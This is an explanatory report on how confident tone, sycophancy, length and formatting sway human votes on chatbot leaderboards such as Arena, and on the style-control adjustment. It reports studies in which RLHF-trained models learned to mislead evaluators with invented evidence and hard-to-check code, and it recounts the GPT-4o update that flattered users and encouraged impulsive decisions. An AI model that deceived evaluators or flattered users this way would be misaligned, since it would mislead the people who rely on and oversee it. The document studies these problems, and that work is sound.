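Confidence is harder to control for than length. A program can count words and bullet points, and a researcher can pad an answer without changing what it claims. But removing the "might" from "this might be a spider bite" changes the claim. And if a chatbot hedges when it is likely to be wrong, a voter who can't check its answers is right to trust the confident ones more.

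However, some models sound confident whether or not they are right. Suppose two models each get 90% of easy questions right and sound certain about them. On hard questions, the first is right half the time and hedges, while the second is right 40% of the time but still sounds certain. A voter who goes by tone will choose the second model on every hard question, although it is wrong more often. People can learn how far to trust their doctor's certainty, but an Arena voter has little chance to do the same with a model, because the models are unnamed and each vote is followed by a new pair. Deducting points for confidence wouldn't solve this, because it would also penalise a model that sounds certain only when it has good reason to.

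### Does a confident tone hide errors?

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports an early test. The researchers instructed several models to write product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides in either an authoritative or a cautious tone. Crowd workers marked the factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The crowd found fewer errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers. The crowd also marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without instructions about tone, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones.

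Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68, but this doesn't show that tone caused the higher ratings, since better answers may sound more assertive. The models also wrote new answers for each instruction, so the content changed along with the tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by changing only words such as "might" and "definitely". They showed each of 800 people one picture with a short moral scenario, an AI model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the model's reasoning. They had sometimes removed a step from the reasoning, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

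| Tone of the reasoning | People who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

The 10-point difference between hedged and confident reasoning is larger than chance would usually produce. The table seems to include explanations with no planted error, because people reported an error in about 58% of the flawed explanations, which is higher than any figure in the table. Some of the difference may therefore reflect fewer false alarms. But the drop was largest for explanations with a missing step, which did contain a real error.

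Agreement and trust barely changed with tone, but that doesn't show the missed errors were harmless, because the study could have failed to detect an effect. People who missed a planted error rated their agreement 0.78 points higher than people who noticed it. If tone affected agreement only by hiding errors, hiding another 10% of them would raise average agreement by roughly 0.08 points, less than the margins of error of about 0.2.

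More confidence isn't always more persuasive. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked 304 Americans to judge facts and opinions before and after reading an AI response. Detailed responses with medium confidence changed beliefs the most. Highly confident responses also changed how strongly people held their beliefs, but were less likely to make them switch sides. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), researchers attached high or low confidence indicators to chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. The confidence level affected trust, but it accounted for only about 0.4% of the variation that the experiment's other factors left unexplained. A developer therefore probably can't raise a model's Arena ranking much just by making its answers sound more confident. Confident wording is more likely to help by making wrong answers harder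 to tell from right ones.

Confident wording can also help readers when it is justified. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate how likely an AI model's answer was to be right, using only the question and the model's explanation. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The overestimate may partly reflect the choice of questions, because the researchers deliberately included many where the models had low confidence in their answers. As a result, the models got only 50% to 63% right, which is worse than most users would expect.

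Steyvers and colleagues then varied the wording of the explanations. When the confidence expressed in the wording matched the probability that the model assigned to its answer, people estimated more accurately how likely the answer was to be correct, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An evaluation that removed all signs of confidence would lose this benefit.

### Can a model learn to hide its errors?

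If people approve of convincing mistakes, training on their approval may produce more of them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers usually train a model to earn high scores from a reward model.

The two tasks were to write a program and to answer a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for the choice. The researchers trained the question-answering model once with a reward model built from Arena votes and once with a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded code that passed two simple tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language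 to judge answers from before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Increase in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

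Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. After one version of the training, evaluators were wrong about the reading questions 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

The trained models had become better at arguing for wrong answers. They invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators hadn't become lazier, since they used the full three minutes for each reading question and spent slightly longer on the trained models' programs (558 seconds, up from 540). When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, not the training method.

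The evaluators had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which would take roughly 15 minutes to read. The reading results therefore apply to people who can't fully check an answer, as is often true of Arena's voters. But the evaluators saw one answer at a time, while an Arena voter sees two and can take a disagreement between the answers as a sign that one is wrong. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters, and dated from 2023, so the size of the effect may be very different today.

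### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it flatters users or agrees with them when it shouldn't. A model isn't sycophantic for agreeing with a correct statement, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 human choices between pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected to train its models. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, and a regression estimated how much each feature affected which answer people chose, with the others held equal. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, though people also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, equivalent to roughly 42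 Arena points.

They also gave crowd workers pairs of answers to 266 common misconceptions. One answer corrected the mistaken user and explained why. The other argued that the user was right, and the researchers had picked it from 4,096 attempts as the most convincing. Five people judged each pair without internet access. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. These judges didn't hold the mistaken beliefs, so the experiment tested whether they could recognize a persuasive falsehood, not whether they liked being told they were right. On Arena, the voter usually wrote the prompt, so flattery may have a stronger effect there.

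In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) studied 12,759 Arena battles in which the user had made a claim. They used an AI grader to judge whether the claim was valid and to score how far each answer endorsed it. Users preferred the answer that agreed more with their claim in 28.4% of the battles and the one that agreed less in 19.8%. In the rest, the two answers agreed equally. The researchers repeated the analysis with HH-RLHF and with Community Alignment, a set of choices by people in five countries.

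| What the user claimed | Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| A valid factual claim | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| A contested moral or interpersonal claim | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| An invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

When two Arena answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time. All else being equal, a model that was always the more agreeable one in such battles would lead by about 30 points across all battles with a claim. As with formatting, though, the more agreeable model may also have been the better one.

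Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the theory that human feedback teaches models to flatter people because people generally like agreement. That is a fair reading of the three datasets together, since preferences for agreement were often strong where the user was right. The results are less reassuring for Arena, where the largest gap in the table is for invalid moral and interpersonal claims, such as a user's unfair account of a quarrel. That figure is uncertain because the researchers required only 100 comparisons per category, and the margin of error at that minimum would be about ±13 points. On their stricter measure, which counts only clearly inappropriate agreement, Arena's preferred answers did slightly worse than the rejected ones.

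### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Its early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse because they can favour agreeable answers.

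The update had passed its tests before release. OpenAI had given it to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers, and how they used the service. The results suggested people liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were worried about its tone, but OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy and had no specific test for it. It released the update because of the positive user results, despite the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

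OpenAI published no figures from these tests and made several changes at once, so its account can't show how much of the problem came from user ratings. It does show that a model can pass a side-by-side preference test and still be withdrawn by its developer within days. More votes probably wouldn't have helped, because the problem was partly timing. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone may enjoy hearing that their business plan is brilliant, then invest their savings and regret it a month later. Arena's voters also judge an answer before acting on it.

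OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as sycophancy and deception as a possible reason to block a launch, even when user tests look good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models before release. OpenAI published its account too soon after the rollback to show whether these changes worked.

### How often does the crowd pick the better answer?

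Later checks found somewhat less agreement than the 73% to 83% that Chiang and colleagues reported between experts and Arena's crowd. In *Search Arena* (2025), a study of votes on models that can search the web, three experts judged 100 battles and agreed with users in 68% of those without ties. In a small test in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people's choices matched an AI judge's correctness scores in 41 of 57 pairs, or 72%. All of these rates are above the 50% expected from choosing between two answers at random, but many votes may still be wrong.

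Surge AI reported a much worse figure. It disagreed with 52% of the 500 Arena votes it reviewed. In one example, the winning answer said that a round 9-inch cake pan is the same size as a rectangular 9-by-13-inch one, but the round pan covers about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. In another, the winning answer was wrong about when Dorothy says a line in *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge blames voters who skim for two seconds and reward length, formatting and confidence.

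Surge has a commercial interest in this criticism because it sells expert annotation. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* lists it among companies whose public benchmarks help them sell data and evaluation services. Surge doesn't explain in its post how it chose the 500 votes or counted ties, which makes the 52% hard to interpret. If every vote were a choice between two answers, the result would mean voters did no better than chance. That can't be true of Arena's votes in general, because random votes would give every model about the same score. If Surge counted a disagreement whenever only one side chose a tie, the votes could still often be right. The two examples are real failures, but they don't show how common such failures are.

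*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) provides more evidence that voters miss errors. It checked 50 cases from people's conversations with chatbots. Twelve responses contained factual claims, and nine of those responses had at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author. In two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user dismissed correct answers about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda, so a voter may also reject a fact after reading it carefully.

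Arena doesn't seem to have answered Surge directly, but in July 2026 it introduced an optional ranking that includes factual accuracy. Arena acknowledged that people are slow to check facts by hand and that their votes may not always reflect accuracy. Its system extracts claims from a random sample of battles, and AI agents search the web to estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a larger difference counts as a stronger win. A Bradley–Terry model is then fitted to the human votes and the factual results together, with the latter weighted at 25% by default.

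Arena checked more than 2 million claims this way. On the text leaderboard, answers contained five checkable claims on average, and 87% were true. If errors were spread at random, about half of all answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim. Voters therefore have many chances to miss a mistake.

Models' scores from human votes had only a weak positive correlation with their factual scores, and most of the top models lost points as Arena increased the weight on facts. This doesn't prove that voters reward inaccuracy, because the leaders of any ranking tend to fall when a second, weakly related measure is added. They were at the top partly because they did unusually well on the first measure. A more direct test would be to take battles where one answer was clearly more accurate and count how often it won.

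### What would make votes more accurate?

The simplest remedy, asking voters to rate accuracy and appeal separately, may not fully work, because tone still affected people's judgment when Hosking and colleagues asked them specifically about factual errors. When shown answers that belonged to a different request, people rightly marked them as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in them, although a mismatched answer is no more likely to be false. A bad overall impression seems to affect the accuracy rating. The French government's site, compar:IA, collects reactions to individual messages as well as an overall vote, but Termignon and colleagues combine both in a ranking that they describe as a measure of preference, not task performance.

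Arena's automated accuracy score avoids this spillover because voters don't supply it, but it counts every claim equally, regardless of importance. A medical answer with nine true background facts and one dangerous error about the dose would score about 90%, higher than the 80% or so for an answer with the right dose and one trivial mistake among five claims.

Removing careless voters would help less than Surge's criticism suggests. The mismatched answers in Hosking and colleagues' study also served as an attention check, and people rated them below the proper answers more than 97% of the time. Yet annotators recruited in much the same way overlooked factual errors. They were paying attention, but a reader who doesn't already know the facts will miss many errors.

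More time and access to sources should therefore help, but none of these experiments gave similar voters different amounts of time or compared voters with and without a search engine. Tools also help only if people use them to check the part that is wrong. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study could run the code and write their own tests, but still accepted 48% of the wrong programs the model wrote after its training.

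Using experts partly solves the problem. Experts found errors that the crowd in Hosking and colleagues' study had missed, and OpenAI's testers noticed something that had not shown up in its user tests. But the experts in Chiang and colleagues' study sometimes disagreed with each other, and few people are experts in everything that visitors ask about.

Rewriting answers so that only the tone changes helps measure the bias. Park and colleagues used this method to show that tone affects how often people report errors, but they didn't ask anyone to choose between two answers. Repeating their experiment with pairs of answers would show how many votes a confident tone adds. The result wouldn't correct existing votes, because a model's tone varies between answers and its confidence is sometimes justified.

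When a question has a known answer, an evaluation can show it to the voters. Under the protocol in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators see the reference answer and are told to judge correctness first, considering length, fluency and formatting only to break a tie. The researchers didn't measure how much this changed people's choices, but it removes voters' main reason to rely on tone, which is not knowing the answer. It can't help with requests that have no reference answer, such as for comfort after a divorce or an opinion on a business plan, where flattery is most tempting.

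## Can length and formatting be taken out of the scores?

Length and formatting can only partly be taken out of the scores. Arena can estimate how much they raise a model's chance of winning and subtract that advantage from its score. This adjustment, called style control, works well when the extra length is padding. When the extra length is useful content, style control also removes some real quality, and it isn't possible to tell from the votes whether it has removed the effect of padding or real quality.

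LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced the method in August 2024. It was a response to people who wondered why GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high on Arena, and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than their users expected.

### Adding style to the regression

The Bradley–Terry model explains each vote by the difference between two strengths. Style control adds four more differences, one for each feature it measures:

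log-odds that A beats B = (ξ_A − ξ_B) + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × headers + γ₃ × lists + γ₄ × bold

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. Length is the difference in tokens between the two answers, and the other features are differences in the number of headers, lists and bold passages. Each coefficient γ measures how much its feature helps. The regression estimates the strengths and coefficients together. The adjusted Arena score comes from ξ and estimates how a model would do if both answers in every battle had the same length and formatting.

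The regression can separate length from strength because the same two models meet on many prompts, and the gap in length between their answers varies. Suppose model A wins 50% of its battles against B when their answers are equally long, and 56% when A's answer is longer. A is the same model in both groups, so the regression attributes the extra 6 percentage points to length. If A's answers were always exactly twice as long as B's, their battles couldn't separate length from strength, and the estimate of length's effect would depend on other pairs of models.

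A gap of 20 tokens is obvious between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but hardly noticeable between answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS therefore divides the difference by the two answers' total length:

length difference = (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

LMSYS divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens get 20/60, or 0.33, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens get 20/1,020, or 0.02. An answer twice as long as the other always gets 0.33. LMSYS treats headers, lists and bold text the same way, then rescales all four features so that each coefficient gives the effect of a change of one standard deviation.

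Scale AI, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers, runs a similar leaderboard inside its own chat app. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) uses the plain difference in tokens instead. In its battles, an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and an answer 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time. A plain difference is simpler, but it treats the 20-token gaps in LMSYS's two pairs as equal.

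### What length was worth in 2024

LMSYS fitted the regression three times, with different features included:

| Feature | Coefficient, all four included | Formatting only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

If two models are equally strong but one writes an answer one standard deviation longer, its chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.249)), or 56%. Multiplying the length coefficient, 0.249, by 174, as for any Bradley–Terry strength, gives a lead of 43 Arena points. An increase of one standard deviation in lists adds 5 points, in headers 4 and in bold text 3.

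How much style control changes a model's score also depends on how the model usually writes. It lowers the score by about 22 points if the model's answers are on average half a standard deviation longer than its opponents', but makes no adjustment for length if they are of average length, however much voters like long answers.

The effect on the rankings was large. Five models had shared 6th place on the unadjusted board, and style control spread them from 4th to 18th:

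| Model | Unadjusted rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Controlling for formatting helped Claude 3 Opus more than controlling for length, although length has the larger coefficient. Presumably it used much less formatting than its rivals. On Arena's ranking for hard prompts, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th, while GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th.

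Scale AI's adjustment also changed the leader of its board. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 1st to 4th, mostly because of its long answers, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat rose from 2nd to 1st.

### Is the current leaderboard adjusted?

Style control began as an option. A copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face from early 2025 lists the adjusted rank beside the ordinary one, with xAI's Grok 3 in 1st place before the adjustment and 3rd after it. Style control must have become the usual setting between then and 26 August 2025, when Arena announced that its search leaderboard would default to ordinary Bradley–Terry scores instead. Arena's changelog, which begins in July 2025, has no entry for the switch to style control.

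The main text leaderboard is almost certainly still adjusted for style. LLM Reference, a site that tracks AI benchmarks, labelled the style-controlled version as the default view in October 2026. It copied the adjusted scores of nine models that were also in Arena's top 15 on 22 November, and all nine were within 4 points of their November scores. Three older models were also still in their adjusted order from 2024, with Claude 3 Opus 268th, GPT-4o mini 277th and Grok-2-mini 287th in November. The unadjusted board in 2024 had placed Opus ten places below the other two.

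In 2026, Arena released its full leaderboard history as a public dataset, with adjusted and unadjusted versions of the text, vision, search and document boards. Anyone can compare the two versions to see how the adjustment affects newer models' scores.

Arena said it left search unadjusted because style has different effects there than in ordinary chat, and it wanted to study them first. One likely difference is the effect of citations. In the Search Arena study, people preferred answers with more citations, even when the cited pages didn't support the claims. Controlling for length and bold text wouldn't remove the effect of that preference on the scores.

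### Emojis and tone

By early 2025, answers from new models seemed more emotional than those from older ones, and Arena's team suspected that this was winning votes. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added the number of emojis and the answer's tone to the regression. A Google model classified the chatbot's tone in each conversation using five labels, from very negative to very positive.

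| Feature | Coefficient, all features | Coefficient, emojis and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 | – |
| Headers | 0.029 | – |
| Lists | 0.020 | – |
| Bold text | 0.014 | – |
| Emojis | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |

The emoji coefficient is close to zero and slightly negative, so emojis don't seem to win votes by themselves. Cheerfulness helps a little. If the tone features are on the same scale as length, none adds more than about 7 points per standard deviation, compared with 41 for length.

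The effect looks larger in the raw win rates, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But these percentages don't account for which models wrote the answers. If the newer, stronger models are also more cheerful, they would win many of those battles whatever their tone. The "negative" label also covers dismissive answers, which may lose because they don't help. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this is because some users ask to be insulted, with prompts such as "Roast me", and like answers that fully comply.

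With controls for length, formatting, emojis and tone, Grok 3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. Arena planned to add the tone adjustment to every category, but its 2026 dataset includes only leaderboards with and without style control.

### Correcting an AI judge

AlpacaEval, an automated test that uses an AI judge, has the same problem. The judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model, and the score is the share of comparisons the model wins. In 2024 Yann Dubois and colleagues published a length-controlled version. It fits a regression to the judge's verdicts, with terms for the model, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length, then recalculates the score with the length term set to zero.

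The length term is tanh(d/σ), where d is the difference in length between the answer and the baseline's, and σ is the standard deviation of such differences. The term levels off as d grows. If σ is 400 tokens, an answer 400 tokens longer than the baseline's gets 0.76, one 800 tokens longer gets 0.96, and no answer can get more than 1. Unlike Arena's formula, this one doesn't depend on the total length, so a 20-token difference counts the same between short answers as between long ones.

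Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling the baseline model to be brief or wordy. Its win rate ranged from 23% to 64% before the correction and from 42% to 52% after it. The correction also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The higher correlation makes sense if AI judges favor longer answers more than people do, as the studies of human and AI preferences suggest.

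AlpacaEval's developers could check their length correction against human votes, because AlpacaEval is meant to predict those votes. Arena has no similar check for style control, because its scores already come from human votes. A closer match with those votes can't show that style control has removed the right amount of the effect of length and formatting.

Researchers can also correct the judge itself. Liu and colleagues edited the final layer of five reward models to make their scores depend less on features such as length and confidence. On 1,000 Arena battles in which voters chose the shorter answer, the models' average agreement with the voters rose from 32.8% to 50.8%. The test favours the method, since the shorter answer always won and almost any edit that lowers the scores of longer answers would therefore raise agreement.

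### When the adjustment removes real quality

Suppose model L usually makes one more useful suggestion than model S. Each suggestion makes an answer one standard deviation longer and raises its log-odds of winning by 0.249. Voters care only about the suggestions, and L wins 56% of the battles, a lead of 43 points. The regression includes the length of the answers but not their content. Because longer answers win more often, it gives length a coefficient of 0.249, which removes L's entire lead. L and S then have equal scores, although L gives better answers.

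If the extra words had been padding that impressed hurried voters, the adjustment would have been right, but the votes and adjusted scores would have been exactly the same. LMSYS acknowledges this limit, giving the example of a model that writes out its reasoning step by step, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate.

Some evidence suggests that the length coefficient reflects a good deal of content as well as length. When Bharadwaj and colleagues held content roughly equal, people tended to reject the longer answer and strongly preferred the more structured one. In Arena's regression, by contrast, length has a large positive coefficient and formatting has tiny ones. The most natural explanation is that Arena's voters were often rewarding what the longer answers said. If so, style control lowers the scores of models with long answers too much. It is hard to tell by how much,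 because people in the experiment may have read more carefully than Arena's voters do.

A coefficient can also include the effect of a feature the regression leaves out. When LMSYS controlled only for formatting, lists had a coefficient of 0.111, which fell to 0.031 when LMSYS added length. Answers with more lists also tend to be longer, so most of the apparent effect of lists came from length or from something else that comes with length.

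Confidence could cause the same error. Suppose voters like confident wording but don't care about length, and an answer one standard deviation more confident than its rival gains 0.5 in log-odds, or 87 points. The regression doesn't include confidence, so if confidence has a correlation of 0.5 with length, length gets a coefficient of about 0.25 despite having no effect. Now take a model whose answers are one standard deviation more confident than its opponents' and one standard deviation shorter. A perfect adjustment would subtract the 87 points it gained from confidence. Style control instead adds 43 points to compensate for its shorter answers, even though their length didn't affect the votes.

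Scale AI's control for loading time raises a similar difficulty. Its users preferred answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they assumed the model was thinking harder, which was sometimes true. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking, which works through a problem before answering, fell from 2nd to 7th when Scale AI controlled for loading time alone, but only to 3rd with all the controls together. If the extra time improved its answers, part of the drop to 7th was a penalty for quality. Scale AI found that thinking helped on harder prompts, and it warns that unmeasured features may explain some of its results.

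### Can developers switch to features that nobody controls?

Length and formatting can be taken out of the scores, but developers still have a strong incentive to find other ways to gain points. Once Arena adjusts for length, padding an answer no longer raises a model's score on average, so a developer would do better to work on something outside the formula. Its four features don't include tables, links, emojis, flattery or a confident tone. On the crowded November 2026 board, a trick worth 10 points could move a model up more than a dozen places.

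The experimental Llama 4 Maverick is the best-known possible example of a developer adapting to style control. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, the version Meta released lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers that voters had seen on Arena. The near-zero emoji coefficient suggests that emojis had little effect on votes, and the model's fall under the wider adjustment may have come from length, tone or formatting. The episode doesn't show that a developer was trying to get around style control, because Arena's team was still presenting tone as an extension to it that month, and the headlines were about the model's unadjusted 2nd place. There is good evidence that developers tune models to please voters, but much less that style control has changed how they do it.

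LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that the style coefficients stayed fairly stable in votes up to July 2025, which suggests that voters' tastes weren't changing much. The regression has no coefficients for other features, so it doesn't show whether models were moving towards them.

Outsiders could look for such a shift. LMArena released 140,000 battles with the length and formatting counts attached, and its Arena-Rank code includes an example that produces the style-controlled board. A researcher could add a count of tables or of words like "might" and see which models fall. But Arena can only control for a trick after someone has thought of measuring it.

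The adjustment formula itself can also raise a model's score. If a model's answers become one standard deviation shorter without losing any votes, its unadjusted score stays the same and its adjusted score rises by about 43 points. If the cut text was padding, the change is worth encouraging. But the size of the increase comes from an average over all models and prompts, so it may be far more than the change is worth to readers.

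### Changing the answers instead of the scores

**Random assignment.** In some battles, Arena could randomly tell one of the models to answer briefly or in detail, so that length would no longer depend on the model or the question. About 9,600 votes would be enough to measure length's effect on the win rate to within 1 percentage point, and Arena has collected millions. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run such randomised trials.

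A trial like that would measure the effect of asking for a longer answer, but it would not separate the effect of added useful content from that of padding. Formatting is easier to test, because Arena could show the same answer either with headings and bullets or as plain paragraphs. The measured effect could then replace the formatting coefficients in the regression, though a single average would hide how the effect differs between kinds of text, such as a recipe and a condolence letter.

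**Rewriting.** Another AI model could edit both answers to the same length and layout before anyone votes. This deals with length directly, but the editor can add mistakes, correct them or make clear prose clumsy, as happened when GPT-4o lengthened answers for Bharadwaj and colleagues. Rewriting also leaves its own traces in the text, so Liu and colleagues, who used rewritten answers to teach their system to recognise length, had to add a separate term for changes common to all the rewrites. If the user asked for a poem, rewriting would also change the style, which is a large part of what they want judged.

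The simplest option is for Arena to show every answer as plain text, without headings, bullets or bold, so that voters can't reward them. Length could still influence votes, and tables would become hard to read. Models that organise their answers with headings would also be penalised more than models that write connected paragraphs, even if users of the real product would see those headings displayed properly.

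On Scale AI's leaderboard, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini sometimes appeared in plain text because they didn't format their answers consistently when used through the developer interface, and they tended to rank lower. Controlling for formatting alone moved o3 from 9th to 5th. This is one of the better arguments for adjusting scores, because a developer can often fix missing formatting with a sentence of instructions.

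None of these methods is clearly better than style control for the main leaderboard. Random trials on a small share of battles would be the most useful addition, since they would leave most answers unchanged and show how reliable the formatting coefficients are.

### Why publish both scores?

The unadjusted score reflects which answers visitors prefer as the models write them, so it suits someone choosing a chatbot to use without specifying length or formatting. The adjusted score is more relevant to a company that will tell the model how long its answers should be and how to format them. It is still only an estimate, because a model that does well with long answers may be bad at short ones.

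LMSYS says that what counts as a confounder, meaning a feature that distorts the comparison, is partly a matter of interpretation. Publishing scores from before and after the style adjustment lets readers see how much that choice matters, whereas publishing only one score makes the choice for them. If a model scores 1,500 before the adjustment and 1,495 after it, the choice hardly matters for that model. If it scores 1,500 and 1,460, readers have reason to check what its long answers contain. If half of its length advantage comes from useful content, a fair score would be about 1,480. Unmeasured features such as confidence could still put the fair score outside the range of 1,460 to 1,500.

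The early-2025 board did this well by showing both ranks in adjacent columns. The dataset still contains both versions for the four boards, but most people look at the website. Arena's guide to reading the leaderboards, updated in March (Arena, 2026), explains the score, the rank spread and the filters but doesn't mention style control. A reader who relies on it wouldn't learn that the score may be an estimate of how people would vote if all answers were equally long.

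## Does hiding the models' names keep the vote honest?

Hiding the names stops voters from rewarding a company they like, as long as they can't tell which company's model wrote which answer. It doesn't help with other problems, such as a habit of clicking the left-hand answer or a group voting together to raise one model's ranking.

*Does style matter?* and similar work study how the answer itself affects votes, but the name attached to it can also sway people. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) calls this reputation bias. For example, if two people post the same answer on a question-and-answer site and the better-known one gets more votes, the difference is due to reputation. On Arena, the reputation would belong to a company. A loyal ChatGPT user might favour an answer with OpenAI's name on it, and a developer's employees might vote for their own product. Termignon and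 colleagues hide the models' names on the French site compar:IA to reduce the effects of brands and people's expectations of them.

### How much does a label matter?

The ideal experiment would show people the same answer under the names of two rival AI companies. Researchers have more often compared an AI label with a human label or no label.

In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated the overall quality of the same AI-written advice 0.47 standard deviations higher when it carried an "Expert" label than when it had no label. If a model's name had that much influence on Arena, the model would win about 63% of battles between equally good answers, which corresponds to a lead of more than 90 rating points. Participants in *Me vs. the machine?* rated ChatGPT's advice above human advice only when they didn't know that ChatGPT had written it.

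Other effects were smaller. Students in *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* gave lower marks to exam questions labelled as written by ChatGPT, but the averages differed by less than 0.4 on a seven-point scale. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written political messages moved readers' support for a policy by almost 10 points out of 100. Labelling the author as an AI instead of a human changed that by about 1 point, which could easily be chance, although nearly everyone believed the label. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) found in *The persuasive power of large language models* that a model's perceived national origin didn't affect its persuasiveness. But these last two studies measured persuasion, and an argument can persuade someone who would still vote for the other author.

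In 2025, many users objected to GPT-5 and wanted its predecessor, GPT-4o, back. According to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o*, a user built a site that informally tested this loyalty by showing unnamed answers from both models, and the results people posted were split. People chose whether to take the test and whether to post, so the results are weak evidence about users in general.

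Names can therefore change people's ratings, but none of this shows how much a brand changes a model's Arena score. Arena could measure this by showing the names before the vote in a small, random share of battles and leaving those votes out of the scores. Its existing votes on named models are less useful because visitors choose which models to compare.

### What Arena hides, and when

Arena says it hides the models' names until the visitor votes and doesn't count any vote cast after they appear. Otherwise, a visitor could see that the losing answer came from a favourite company and change the result.

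Unreleased models have codenames, so visitors don't learn what they are even when the names are revealed. Revealing the names of released models satisfies visitors' curiosity, but regular voters also learn to associate a writing style with a company.

### How do the names leak?

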